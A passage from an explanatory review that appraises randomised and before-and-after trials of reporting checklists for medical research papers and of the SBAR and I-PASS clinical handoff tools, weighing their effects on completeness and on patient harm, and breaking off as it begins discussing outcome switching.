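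The conditions favoured the tool, because students working without it had no CONSORT checklist and could not consult other materials. The assessors also looked for the kinds of details that the tool prompted students to include. The experiment shows that people include more of the required details when they have the list in front of them, but it does not show that researchers would use such a tool for their own papers.

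Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, tested a different tool at 46 journals. WebCONSORT combined the main CONSORT checklist with whichever extensions applied to a trial into a single customised list. Authors received a link to it when the journal asked them to revise their paper. The control group got only a tool for drawing the flow diagram. Across 197 trial reports, authors with the customised list reported 51% of the assessed items and the control group reported 47%, a difference of 4 points (95% confidence interval −2 to 10). Cobo and González (2016), in *Taking advantage of unexpected WebCONSORT results*, point out that the researchers had planned for a 15-point improvement, which is well outside that interval.

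At least two differences from COBWEB might explain WebCONSORT's weaker result. Authors received WebCONSORT after they had written and submitted their papers, and it listed the required items without explaining how to satisfy them. The list may also have been too long. Hopewell and colleagues could not establish how many authors had submitted the completed checklist to the journal.

The trial also showed that authors and editors often misidentify the kind of study, which makes a customised checklist of little use. The researchers had to exclude 127 of the 324 randomised manuscripts, mostly because these did not report randomised trials, even though editorial staff had clear instructions to include only such trials. In nearly a quarter of the remaining manuscripts, the author chose an extension that did not apply or missed one that did.

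Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, tested giving help earlier, to 130 authors who were beginning to write up a study. Half received a Word document with headings and items from the appropriate guideline, and links to explanations and examples. The other half received only general advice and a recommendation to use the guideline. The researchers promised everyone a free expert check of the finished manuscript.

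Only 37 authors submitted a manuscript the team could assess. Those with the template fully reported 57% of the items, compared with 50% for those without it. The difference was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval −4.6 to 18.4), so the template might have improved reporting substantially or made it slightly worse. The heavy dropout may also have left the two groups unequal. COBWEB's large effect therefore remains unconfirmed outside the classroom.

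### Reminding peer reviewers

Reviewers read the manuscript anyway, so asking them to look for missing items takes a journal almost no extra effort. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) tested this in two trials, reported in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*. CONSORT-PR covered reports of trial results at seven journals, including *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*. SPIRIT-PR covered trial protocols, the plans researchers write before a trial, at *BMJ Open*. Protocols have their own reporting guideline, SPIRIT.

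For half the manuscripts, the editorial office sent each reviewer an extra email listing ten important and often poorly reported items, with a short description of each. The email asked the reviewer to check for these items and request whatever was missing. The other manuscripts went through the journal's usual review. Neither the authors nor the reviewers knew about the experiment. Two assessors then independently scored the published articles on the ten items, giving credit for an item only if the article included every applicable element.

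| | CONSORT-PR (trial results) | SPIRIT-PR (trial protocols) |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts randomised | 510 | 244 |
| Articles published and assessed | 243 | 178 |
| Items adequately reported, reviewers reminded | 69.3% | 46.1% |
| Items adequately reported, usual review | 66.6% | 45.6% |
| Difference (95% confidence interval) | 2.7 points (−2.6 to 8.0) | 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3) |

The list has ten items, so one item equals ten percentage points. Both intervals are entirely below one extra item per article, the smallest gain that the researchers had considered worthwhile. A lack of room for improvement cannot explain the result for protocols, since more than half of the items were inadequately reported.

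SPIRIT-PR is listed on ClinicalTrials.gov as NCT05820984. Trial registries at first refused to list either study because neither measured anyone's health, but ClinicalTrials.gov added both retrospectively. Both had been on another public register, the Open Science Framework, from the start.

Earlier trials of the same idea were also discouraging. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, combined two trials by one team at the journal *Medicina Clínica*, covering 152 manuscripts. Giving reviewers a checklist raised the quality of the final manuscript by 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.61. Speich and colleagues describe another trial, in which reviewers received the main outcome that the researchers had entered in a trial registry. This did not make the outcomes in the published papers match the registry more often.

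### Where the reviewers' extra requests went

A reminder could fail because reviewers ignore it, or because authors ignore the reviewers. To find out which, Ramirez, Chiaborelli and colleagues (2025), in *Do peer reviewers comment on reporting items as instructed by the journal?*, read the first-round reviews of 533 manuscripts from the two trials. A total of 1,459 people wrote these reviews for the five participating BMJ group journals. The researchers did not know which reviewers had received the reminder when they extracted every request to clarify one of the ten items.

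The reminder did change what reviewers wrote. At least one reviewer requested clarification of 21.1% of the items in the reminded group, against 13.1% in the other, a difference of 8.0 points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 11.1). The difference then shrank:

| Items counted | Reviewers reminded (265 manuscripts) | Usual review (268 manuscripts) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer requested clarification | 560 (21.1%) | 352 (13.1%) | 8.0 points |
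| The journal also published the paper | 308 (11.6%) | 197 (7.4%) | 4.2 points |
| The published paper also reported the item adequately | 173 (6.5%) | 105 (3.9%) | 2.6 points |

Ramirez and colleagues conclude that rejected papers and unmet requests diluted the effect. But every percentage in the table is a share of the items in all the manuscripts, including the rejected ones. The difference falls from 8.0 to 4.2 points largely because requests on rejected papers are no longer counted, while those papers' items stay in the denominator. Reviewers of the papers that were eventually published also responded to the reminder, requesting about 2.1 items per paper if reminded and 1.3 if not.

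Speich and colleagues scored only published articles, so rejection cannot explain why those articles were hardly more complete. Because of rejection, though, much of the reviewers' work never reached readers, unless authors used the comments before submitting to another journal.

Whether authors met the requests matters more. They adequately reported 56.2% of the requested items in the reminded group and 53.3% in the control group. That is about 1.2 items per published paper with the reminder and 0.7 without it, a gain of half an item. The true gain may be smaller, because some of those items may have been adequate before the reviewer asked, and some authors in the control group may have fixed gaps that no reviewer had mentioned. A gain of half an item or less is well within the intervals from the original trials.

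Reviewers also missed many inadequately reported items. Even after the reminder, reviewers of protocols requested clarification of only 21.4% of the items, although more than half were still inadequate in the published versions. Across both trials, the average reminded reviewer requested clarification of 9.0% of the ten items, or less than one item. For more than half of the manuscripts whose reviewers were reminded, no reviewer mentioned a reporting guideline.

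Speich and colleagues suggest that reviewers, who are unpaid and often overworked, may be unwilling to take on another task and may know the guidelines no better than the authors do. Sending the reminder as a separate email may also have limited its effect, since reviewers could easily miss it, and 7% of those in the reminded group had submitted their review before it went out. Some editors also worry that reviewers who check reporting will comment less on a study's importance or novelty.

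### An expert compares the text with the list

Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, tested a much more thorough check at *BMJ Open*. A doctoral student who had worked on adherence to reporting guidelines for two years assessed each manuscript on eight CONSORT items that matter for judging bias, including allocation concealment, blinding and the number of people lost from each group. He used the author's completed checklist to find the relevant passage, then judged the passage itself.

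He then wrote a report for the author, which the editor sent with the ordinary reviews in the decision letter. In a published sample, authors who had only called their trial "double-blind" had to state exactly who was blinded, and those who had not explained how they produced the random sequence had to name the method. For the random sequence, the report included an example sentence from the CONSORT guidance.

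The trial had 24 manuscripts, 12 in each group. After the first round of review, the manuscripts the expert had checked satisfied an average of 7.01 of the eight items, compared with 5.68 for the others. Adjusted for scores at submission, the difference was 1.43 items (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58), or about 18 percentage points.

Those averages depend partly on invented scores. The editors rejected three manuscripts in each group after review, so there were no revised versions to score. The researchers gave each of these six manuscripts a score of eight minus its score at submission, so a manuscript that had satisfied two items counted as satisfying six. They did this because rejecting a poorly reported trial can be an editorial success, but it is a strange way to measure how complete a text is.

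The 18 manuscripts that authors did revise provide better evidence, and they showed a larger difference of 1.75 items (0.80 to 2.75). Six of the nine manuscripts in the expert's group reached the maximum score and two others improved. In the control group, three of the nine improved, by one or two items. The benefit disappears only under the pessimistic assumption that the three rejected manuscripts in the expert's group would not have improved, while the three in the control group would have reached the maximum score. The difference is then 0.03 items (−1.45 to 1.63).

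The trial is very small. The interval for the main result runs from a third of an item to more than two and a half items, and the result depends on one person at one journal. The editors knew which manuscripts he had checked, which might have affected how firmly they pressed the authors. The assessors scored the same eight items he had asked about, so the trial does not show whether the rest of each report got better or worse.

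### Which features make a check effective?

The trials differ in who looked for gaps and in what the author was told about them.

| Trial | Who compared the text with the list | What the author received | Clear improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IICARus | Nobody at the journal | A form to complete | One subitem of 38 |
| WebCONSORT | The author, if anyone | A customised list without explanations | No |
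| COBWEB | The student, while writing | A prompt for each element, with examples | Yes |
| CONSORT-PR and SPIRIT-PR | Reviewers, if they chose to | Whatever the reviewers requested | No |
| *BMJ Open* trial | A trained researcher | A request for each gap, with examples | Yes |

Checking the text seems to matter more than collecting a completed checklist. An author who believes "double-blind" is an adequate description can honestly tick the blinding item and give the page number. Only someone who reads that page will notice that it does not say who was blinded.

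Specific requests also seem to help. In the *BMJ Open* trial, the nine revised manuscripts in the expert's group had satisfied about five of the eight items at submission, and revision made up roughly four-fifths of the shortfall. In the reminder trials, authors adequately reported only about 55% of the items that reviewers had raised. The comparison is rough because the two figures were measured differently, but a request for one named detail is easier to act on than a general complaint about reporting.

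Journals could also give reviewers more specific instructions. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes COBPeer, a tool that makes reviewers answer yes or no for every element of ten CONSORT items. Reviewers also compare the paper's main outcome with the one in the trial registry, which can reveal a change of outcome that the paper alone would not show. But detecting omissions solves only part of the problem if authors can leave them uncorrected.

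It is less clear how expert the checker has to be. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) compared adding a statistician to the reviewers with suggesting checklists to the usual reviewers. Adding a statistician improved reporting, but Blanco and colleagues report that suggesting checklists had no positive effect. Cobo's group published a further trial in 2011, in which a statistician reviewed manuscripts against reporting guidelines. Speich and colleagues cite it as evidence of a strong improvement, while Blanco and colleagues describe its effect as slightly positive and smaller than the researchers had expected. The evidence for expert checkers is promising, but it comes from a few small trials.

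None of the main trials tested a firm rule against publishing incomplete reports. *PLOS ONE* told one group of authors that the ARRIVE form was compulsory, but 31 of that group's 332 accepted papers never had one. The evidence for stricter enforcement comes from studies that were not randomised. Hair and colleagues cite improvements at the *Nature* journals after they made a checklist compulsory and involved editors heavily in applying it. Barnes and colleagues cite a study in which reports became more complete immediately after journals began actively enforcing the CONSORT guideline for abstracts. Other changes at those journals could have contributed to the improvements.

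The *BMJ Open* trial cannot show which feature produced the effect, because it combined a trained reader, a check of the text, specific requests and a letter from the editor who would decide on the paper. A larger trial could separate these by having experts write requests for every manuscript and then randomising whether an editor verifies the revisions before acceptance. Ramirez and colleagues recommend that journal staff verify revisions, which would address the roughly 45% of requests that authors did not meet.

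The main obstacle is time. The expert at *BMJ Open* spent an average of 87 minutes checking eight items in each manuscript, and well-reported manuscripts took him about as long as poorly reported ones. At that rate, checking the 510 manuscripts in CONSORT-PR would have taken about 740 hours. The journal *Trials* already uses expert reviewers to check reporting, and Ramirez and colleagues suggest that other journals could use paid staff, perhaps with help from AI.

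## Did SBAR and I-PASS reduce omissions and harm to patients?

The evidence that SBAR and I-PASS make handoffs more complete is much stronger than the evidence that they prevent harm. Researchers can measure harm as well as completeness because a handoff, unlike a journal checklist, can change what a doctor or nurse does within the hour.

### SBAR

SBAR began in the US Navy's submarine service, and Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider, adapted it for medical use in the early 2000s. Its four headings suit short, urgent messages, such as a nurse's call to a doctor about a patient who is getting worse. Müller, Jürgens and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the communication and patient hand-off tool SBAR on patient safety*, give an example along these lines:

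| Heading | Sample call |
|---|---|
| Situation | "I'm the nurse looking after Mr Lakewood. He is struggling to breathe." |
| Background | "He is 54 and has chronic lung disease. He had been declining slowly, and now he is suddenly much worse." |
| Assessment | "I can't hear air entering his right lung. I think it has collapsed." |
| Recommendation | "Please come now. He may need a chest tube." |

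A nurse may hesitate to tell a doctor what to do, and the last heading makes a suggestion an expected part of the call.

Müller and colleagues found eleven studies in which SBAR was the main change and the researchers measured at least one patient outcome. Eight compared results before and after staff learned SBAR, and three had a control group, only one of which was randomised. The reviewers rated nine of the eleven studies as weak. Of the 26 outcomes measured, eight improved significantly, eleven improved but were not tested for significance, six did not change significantly and one got worse. The reviewers call this moderate evidence in the abstract but describe its quality as low in the discussion.

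The most striking result in the review comes from De Meester and colleagues (2013), who trained hospital nurses to use SBAR when a patient deteriorated. Across 37,239 admissions, unexpected deaths fell from 0.99 to 0.34 per 1,000. If about half the admissions fell in each period, that is roughly 18 deaths before the training and six after. Unplanned admissions to intensive care rose from 13.1 to 14.8 per 1,000. Müller and colleagues count that rise as an improvement, presumably because a clear call can get a sick patient to intensive care sooner. That may be right, but other studies treat such admissions as a sign of harm, so a fall could also have counted as an improvement.

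De Meester's team also checked the notes of patients who had a serious adverse event. After the training, the share with all four SBAR elements rose from 4% to 35%, so nearly two-thirds still lacked at least one. The study had no control group, so something else in the hospital could have reduced the deaths.

The one randomised trial in the review, by Field and colleagues (2011), tested SBAR for calls from nursing homes about warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding. Patients in the SBAR homes spent 4.5% more time with their blood tests in the target range. Preventable harm from warfarin was not clearly lower (odds ratio 0.9, 95% confidence interval 0.5 to 1.4).

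A later German trial, described in McCarthy, Motala and colleagues' 2025 review, *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions*, came closer to isolating the effect of the headings themselves. Doctors in seven intensive-care wards used a tablet at shift changes. In some periods it displayed ISBAR3, an extended version of SBAR, and in others it displayed a list of details such as vaccination and insurance status. Doctors therefore always had a tablet and a checklist, and only the content changed. Across 1,038 admissions, deaths, length of stay and readmission to intensive care did not differ significantly. Those outcomes depend on far more than handoffs, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Organ function in the first 24 hours did differ, but it was worse with ISBAR3 according to McCarthy and colleagues and better according to the AHRQ version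 of the same review.

Teaching people SBAR does not ensure that they use it on the ward. McCarthy and colleagues report that the studies with large gains in adherence all took place in classrooms, while those in clinical settings found small to moderate gains. They rate the evidence that SBAR improves patient safety as low certainty.

### The five parts of I-PASS

Amy Starmer and Christopher Landrigan, paediatricians in Boston, developed I-PASS with colleagues for doctors changing shifts. For Mrs Dunn, the invented patient with pneumonia, a handoff in this format might run as follows:

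| Part | What the two doctors cover |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | She needs close watching tonight. |
| Patient summary | She is 78 and has pneumonia in the right lung. She is on two litres of oxygen a minute, is allergic to penicillin and does not want resuscitation. |
| Action list | Give ten units of insulin at 22:00. Look for the result of the test for bacteria in her blood. |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | If she needs more oxygen, arrange a scan for a clot in the lung. |
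| Synthesis by receiver | The night doctor repeats the main points and asks about anything unclear. |

The ward's eight-item template had no item for the suspected clot. A heading for contingency plans might have prompted the day doctor to mention it, though the doctor would still have had to think of it. The synthesis also lets the day doctor hear whether the night doctor has understood, which a written form cannot do.

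I-PASS is also the name of a larger programme. In the nine-hospital study, Starmer (2014) and colleagues combined the mnemonic with six other components:

- a two-hour workshop on teamwork and handoffs
- an hour of role-play
- a computer module for private study
- training for senior doctors
- forms on which senior doctors recorded what they observed and gave feedback
- a campaign with a logo and posters

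The hospitals also built the headings into the software that doctors used for written handoffs.

An earlier version of the programme, with a different mnemonic, reduced medical errors on two children's wards in one hospital from 33.8 to 18.3 per 100 admissions and preventable adverse events from 3.3 to 1.5, according to McCarthy and colleagues. The programme also moved handoffs to a quiet, private room and brought separate groups of doctors together for a single handoff. Either change might have helped without a template.

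### Nine hospitals, before and after

Starmer and colleagues then tested I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada between 2011 and 2013. Each hospital collected data for six months, introduced the programme over the next six, and collected data again for six more. The two measurement periods covered the same months, which matters because children's wards admit different illnesses in winter and summer.

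Research nurses measured omissions by checking 432 written documents, covering 5,752 patient entries, for nine elements. Four came from the I-PASS headings: illness severity, patient summary, to-do list and contingency plans. The others were allergies, code status, medicines, dated laboratory results and dated vital signs. The nurses also listened to recordings of 207 handoff sessions for the same four I-PASS elements and for whether the receiver repeated the information back. All 14 measures rose significantly. Spoken handoffs took only slightly longer, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4 before.

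The researchers measured harm separately. At each hospital, a nurse reviewed the ward's records and orders five days a week and collected error reports from nurses and doctors. Two doctors then classified each suspected incident. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

| Type of incident | Before, per 100 admissions | After, per 100 admissions | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | Yes |
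| Preventable adverse events | 4.7 | 3.3 | Yes |
| Harms not caused by error | 3.0 | 2.8 | No |
| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 | Yes |
| Errors in taking a history or examining the patient | 0.8 | 0 | Yes |
| Other errors, or errors of several kinds | 4.3 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 | No |
| Errors in procedures | 1.5 | 1.6 | No |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events by 30%. The rate of harms not caused by errors, which better handoffs should not affect, barely changed. This makes it less likely that patients in the second period were simply at lower risk of harm in general.

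The medication results are harder to reconcile with the idea that required content caused the improvement. After the training, written handoffs included allergies and medicines more often, yet medication errors, which made up almost half of all errors, did not fall significantly. Many medication errors, such as miscalculated doses, may have nothing to do with handoffs. But if completed headings prevent harm by supplying missing facts, medication errors should be among the errors that fall.

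About two-fifths of the fall in the overall error rate came from the category for other errors and errors of several kinds. Errors in histories and examinations fell from 43 to zero. This is surprising for such a common task, and it may reflect a change in how people recorded or classified incidents as well as a change in care.

### How far to trust the nine-hospital result

The greatest weakness is that each hospital was compared only with its own past, with no control hospital during the same months. Hospitals often run several safety projects at once, so any other project that began in the intervening year could have contributed to the fall.

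Sorting the incidents also required difficult judgements. The two doctors had to decide whether each was an adverse event, an error that caused no harm, or neither. They agreed 70% of the time before discussing their differences, but some of that agreement would have happened by chance. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

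Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.47, which implies that the doctors would have agreed about 43% of the time by chance. Their actual agreement was about 27 percentage points higher, out of a possible 57. They agreed 72% of the time on whether an adverse event was preventable, with a kappa of 0.44.

Inconsistent judgements would mostly make a real difference harder to detect. They could create a false difference only if they were biased differently before and after the programme, but the doctors did not know which period an incident came from. The nurses who found the incidents did know, so a nurse who expected the programme to make care safer might have flagged fewer doubtful cases afterwards, and the doctors would never have seen the ones left out. Starmer and colleagues tried to limit this bias by training the nurses in a standard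 procedure and keeping the study's investigators out of data collection.

The research nurses who checked the handoffs also knew whether each one came from before or after the intervention. This knowledge would have little effect on how they scored a closed item such as allergies. It could matter more for the patient summary, which counted as present if it contained at least three of five components, such as the events leading to admission and the active plans.

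The results also varied greatly between hospitals. Error rates fell significantly at six of the nine and rose at two, from 22.1 to 26.0 and from 19.0 to 20.2 per 100 admissions, although neither rise was significant. Starmer and colleagues found better handoffs at all nine, so at some hospitals handoffs became more complete without a detectable fall in errors. They suggest the hospitals may have detected errors differently or applied the programme unevenly, or that the study had too few patients at some sites.

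Much of the overall improvement came from two hospitals with very high initial error rates. The rate fell from 54.0 to 29.8 errors per 100 admissions at one and from 56.3 to 39.8 at the other. Without these two hospitals, the published counts show a fall from 17.3 to 15.1, or 13% instead of 23%. They still belong in the analysis, because places with many errors may have the most to gain. But unusually high rates also tend to fall on their own when measured again, and without a control group, researchers cannot tell how much of the fall was due to the programme.

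### A randomised trial in Argentina

*Implementing a program to improve handoffs and reduce adverse events* (Jorro-Barón, Suarez-Anzorena and colleagues, 2021) reports the final results of a trial of a Spanish version of the whole programme in six children's intensive-care units. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every unit starts without the programme and adopts it at a randomly chosen time. Because some units have the programme while others are still waiting for it, researchers can allow for changes over time that affect all the units, which a simple before-and-after comparison cannot do.

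After the programme was introduced, the share of written handoffs that stated how ill the patient was rose from 0.7% to 94.5%, and the share of spoken handoffs in which the receiver repeated the key points rose from 1.3% to 87.6%. The researchers say that the observers who scored the handoffs did not know which period each one came from. The posters and stickers on display must have made it easy to guess, but bias alone could hardly produce changes this large.

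Preventable harm did not fall. Reviewers searched 1,465 patient records for 37 signs of possible harm, such as a dose of naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose and may mean someone prescribed too much. A doctor then judged whether harm had occurred and whether it was preventable. The estimated rate was 60.4 preventable adverse events per 1,000 days in hospital in both periods (risk ratio 1.0, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.34). The abstract of the first version, posted in 2020, gives the ratio as 1.21, but that version's results table and the final article give 1.0.

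In the nine-hospital study, preventable adverse events were 30% less common after the programme than before. The Argentine interval just excludes a reduction that large, but it includes smaller ones. The nine-hospital study's published counts imply an interval of roughly 15% to 42% for the reduction, if each event was independent of the others. A true reduction of between 15% and 26% would fit both studies.

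The Argentine team chose the trial's size to detect a much larger effect, a fall in preventable adverse events from 12% to 4.5%, and then had fewer admissions than expected. They also followed some units for only four months after the programme began, and two units missed the attendance target for role-play sessions.

The two studies measured harm in very different settings and ways. The average stay in the Argentine records was almost 11 days, so the rate of 60.4 per 1,000 days is about 65 preventable events per 100 stays, compared with 4.7 per 100 admissions at the start of the nine-hospital study. Children in intensive care are much more vulnerable and undergo more procedures, and reviewers looking for 37 specific clues may find events that other methods miss. About a third of the Argentine events were infections acquired in hospital, which better handoffs would probably do little to prevent.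 Starmer and colleagues found no change in such infections either. Including many harms unrelated to handoffs makes it harder to detect a reduction in the harms that handoffs cause.

Jorro-Barón and colleagues also asked doctors whether important information was often lost during shift changes. Before the programme 41.5% agreed, and afterwards 44.8% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Observers found far more of the required elements in handoffs after the programme, but the doctors who relied on those handoffs did not report that information was lost less often. The training may have made them more alert to gaps, or the added elements may not have been the information they had been missing.

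### Other trials

Parent and colleagues (2018) ran another stepped-wedge trial, in eight adult intensive-care units at two American teaching hospitals. Doctors reported that a poor handoff had left them unprepared after 10.2% of handoffs before the training and 7.2% after it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.19 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.74), which suggests a far larger benefit than the unadjusted ratio of about 0.68, so the estimate depends heavily on the statistical adjustment. The doctors also knew whether they had received the training when they rated their own preparation. The researchers found no change in length of stay, time on a ventilator or the need to reinsert a breathing tube.

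Randomised trials of other formats have found a similar pattern. *Physician inpatient handoffs* (Allen-Dicker, Kerwin and colleagues, 2024) includes a 1996 trial in which doctors used a standard handoff card. They rated 5.8% of handoffs with the card as poor, compared with 14.9% without it, but patients did not go home sooner. A 2017 trial among surgeons compared formal handoffs, which took 20.6 minutes, with short, focused ones, which took 6.7. There were 15.9 adverse events per 100 admissions with the formal handoffs and 17.5 with the focused ones, a difference that chance could explain. Hospitals have to weigh any reduction in harm from the formal version against about 14 extra minutes per handoff.

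Some non-randomised studies report large benefits. Mueller and colleagues (2016) introduced an electronic handoff tool at one American hospital, and errors due to handoff mistakes fell from 2.47 to 0.95 per 100 patient-days. This suggests that software can help outside the I-PASS programme, but neither this study nor the nine-hospital study had a control group.

### The 32-hospital study

In 2022, Starmer, Landrigan and colleagues published a study of I-PASS in 32 hospitals, including community hospitals and adult wards. These hospitals received coaching, but much less money and administrative help than the original nine. According to Harvard Medical School, where both developers work, adverse events fell by 47%.

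| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Complete spoken handoffs | 20% | 66% |
| Complete written handoffs | 10% | 74% |
| High-quality spoken patient summaries | 39% | 81% |
| High-quality written patient summaries | 21% | 78% |
| High-quality synthesis by the receiver | 31% | 83% |

These figures extend the evidence on content to many more kinds of hospital. Assessors also judged the quality of the patient summaries, which goes a little beyond checking whether a heading was filled. After the programme, a third of spoken handoffs and a quarter of written ones were still incomplete.

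The evidence on harm is weaker. The 47% figure comes from error reports, which depend on what people notice and choose to record. Doctors who have spent months improving handoffs may become more likely to report a problem, which would hide a benefit, or less likely to blame a problem on the handoff, which would exaggerate the benefit. The supervising doctors who collected the data on spoken handoffs were also helping to introduce the programme at their hospitals. Like the nine-hospital study, this one compared each hospital with its own earlier results.

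By then the developers had a financial interest in the result. Starmer and Landrigan co-founded the I-PASS Patient Safety Institute, which sells training and software to hospitals. They disclosed that they own shares in the company and that it pays them. Boston Children's Hospital also owns shares. The company was founded in 2016, so this interest cannot have influenced the nine-hospital study, although the researchers in that study were already testing their own programme.

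### Shahian's defence of I-PASS

David Shahian's editorial on the Argentine trial, *I-PASS handover system*, appeared in the same journal as the trial. He argues that hospitals should adopt I-PASS despite the trial's result, and calls the evidence for I-PASS overwhelming. He declared no competing interests. Some parts of his argument are stronger than others.

Shahian points out that a patient's outcome depends on many things besides handoffs, so a real improvement in communication may have little visible effect. This is a fair criticism of studies that measure only deaths or length of stay, including the trial by Parent and colleagues. It applies less to the Argentine trial, which measured preventable harm directly. However, reviewers in that trial relied on patient records and would have missed any harm that nobody wrote down. Starmer and colleagues collected daily reports from staff as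 well as reviewing records.

He also suggests that children's intensive-care units are so careful that handoffs leave little to improve. The Argentine units do not fit that description well. They may have been careful in other ways, but before the trial their doctors complained of long, disorganised handoffs full of interruptions, and the rate of preventable harm was high.

A stepped-wedge trial can understate an intervention's effect if units start improving before their turn. Shahian thinks this early improvement may have happened in Argentina, because the doctors knew that researchers were interested in handoffs. The control units had plainly not adopted I-PASS, since almost none of their written handoffs stated how ill the patient was and almost none of their spoken handoffs ended with a synthesis. But they could have improved in ways the observers did not score.

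Shahian's broadest argument is that randomised trials are a poor way to study complicated changes in how people work. He quotes Donald Berwick, an American expert on improving health care, who called the randomised trial "an impoverished way to learn" about such changes. Berwick argued that success depends on leadership, local history and the details of how a hospital introduces a change, and that a trial reporting only an average can hide these influences. Hospitals can learn by closely observing why a programme worked in one place and failed in another. But the same complexity makes before-and-after studies harder to trust. Reports of success from individual hospitals are also an unreliable guide if hospitals where nothing improved are less likely to publish.

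Shahian argues that waiting for certainty about I-PASS could be worse than adopting it, because it is inexpensive, easy to teach, and has few if any harmful effects. In Argentina, it lengthened handoffs from 6.0 to 7.3 minutes per patient, though the total time for each shift change did not rise. A hospital could reasonably adopt I-PASS on weak evidence because the cost and risk are low, but that does not strengthen the evidence that it prevents harm. Müller and colleagues raise a related concern that once people believe SBAR has solved a problem, they may stop looking for better solutions.

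Shahian's argument would be easier to judge if the studies differed in only one respect.

| Study | Led by the developers? | Randomised? | Setting | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-ward study (2013) | Yes | No | Children's wards | Preventable harm fell by more than half |
| Nine hospitals (2014) | Yes | No | Children's wards | Preventable harm fell by 30% |
| Parent and colleagues (2018) | No | Yes | Adult intensive care | No change in clinical outcomes |
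| Jorro-Barón and colleagues (2021) | No, though both developers advised | Yes | Children's intensive care | No change in preventable harm |
| 32 hospitals (2022) | Yes | No | Many kinds | Reported adverse events fell by 47% |

The developers' studies found less harm with I-PASS, but the two independent trials did not. The independent trials were also the only randomised ones, and both took place in intensive care. These five studies cannot show whether the results differ because the developers ran the programme better, because their before-and-after design exaggerated its benefits, or because I-PASS works on ordinary wards but not in intensive care.

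A few smaller studies do not fit this pattern, but they are inconclusive. Dewar and colleagues (2019), who were not among the original developers, linked a handoff programme to fewer errors and preventable adverse events on a family-medicine ward. Their result suggests that a positive finding does not require the developers' involvement, but because the study was not randomised, it leaves open whether such a finding requires a before-and-after design. Sonoda and colleagues (2021) also taught I-PASS to family doctors. Unexpected calls from the ward fell from 54.4% to 36.2%. Medical errors rose from six to ten, but these numbers are too small to interpret.

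### What recent reviews conclude

Reviewers describe much the same evidence quite differently. McCarthy and colleagues conclude with moderate certainty that I-PASS reduces errors and adverse events. The study designs alone would have justified only low certainty. The reviewers raised the rating partly because the theory behind I-PASS is persuasive and similar methods have worked in aviation, and partly because the studies described their settings and how they introduced the programme. Yet they acknowledge that the evidence of benefit comes almost entirely from the developers, that stronger studies elsewhere more often found no clinical benefit, and that neither randomised trial of I-PASS found a significant clinical benefit. A persuasive theory gives reason to expect that fuller handoffs prevent harm, but the trials were supposed to test that theory.

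Allen-Dicker and colleagues review a wider range of programmes to improve handoffs between hospital doctors, and call the results mixed. Only six of the 42 studies they found were randomised. Adverse events fell significantly in three of the 16 studies that measured them, and medical errors in three of seven. None of the four studies that measured deaths found a significant improvement. Many of the studies were small, and half lasted less than about four and a half months, so a useful programme could have failed to show a significant effect. Programmes that combined training with a structural change, such as new software or a fixed time for handoffs, succeeded more often than those that did only one.

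Right Decisions' *handover communication*, which is Scottish guidance, finds that structured handoffs improve the quality and quantity of the information staff pass on. However, it finds that the evidence for them is not robust and includes no reported effect on outcomes such as deaths.

The newest studies add little evidence on harm. *Intrahospital Handovers before and after the Implementation of ISBAR Communication*, published in 2024, cites a Norwegian survey in which 95% of nurses said that a version of SBAR had improved treatment and safety. It still calls for well-run clinical trials of whether such tools make transfers out of intensive care safer. *Impact of I-PASS handover training on compliance and communication quality*, a 2026 audit at a teaching hospital, had 13 respondents and repeated its measurements about a week after the training. An audit this small and short can show whether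 staff have started to use a format, but not whether they will keep using it or whether patients are safer.

A trial that could settle the question would have to be large. If preventable adverse events occurred at the nine-hospital study's starting rate of 4.7 per 100 admissions, a trial with two equal groups would need about 6,400 admissions in total for an 80% chance of detecting a 30% reduction. It would need about 27,500 to detect a 15% reduction, which the existing studies leave open. A trial that randomised whole wards would need even more, because patients on the same ward share staff and routines. To test whether the required content matters, researchers would also have to give both groups the same training and feedback and vary only the headings.

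## What can a completed template still leave out?

A text can satisfy every item on its template and still omit something important. An author can include only selected content under an item, or a fact may fit none of the items. A list may also draw attention away from whatever is not on it. Researchers have carefully measured selective content in reports of medical trials. The evidence on facts that fit no item is mostly descriptive, and the effect on attention is largely untested.

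### Outcome switching

Before a trial starts, its researchers should list the outcomes they will measure. Most trials have one or two primary outcomes, on which the main conclusion rests, and several secondary ones. After seeing the results, researchers can report the outcomes that turned out well and drop others, which is called outcome switching.

If researchers test a useless drug on 14 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 51% chance that at least one will show a significant difference by luck. Readers who see all 14 results can treat a single success with suspicion. If the report contains only that result and four others, the drug looks more promising.

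*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) measured how far published trial reports depart from their plans. The team examined all 67 trials published over six weeks of 2015 in five leading medical journals, all on CONSORT's public list of endorsers. For each trial, a researcher identified the outcomes planned before the trial began, using the protocol or, if there was none, the registry entry from that time. The researcher then searched the report and its appendices for every planned outcome. A second person checked the work and a senior academic repeated it. If a trial's authors disclosed a change to an outcome, the team counted it as correctly reported, because CONSORT allows declared changes.

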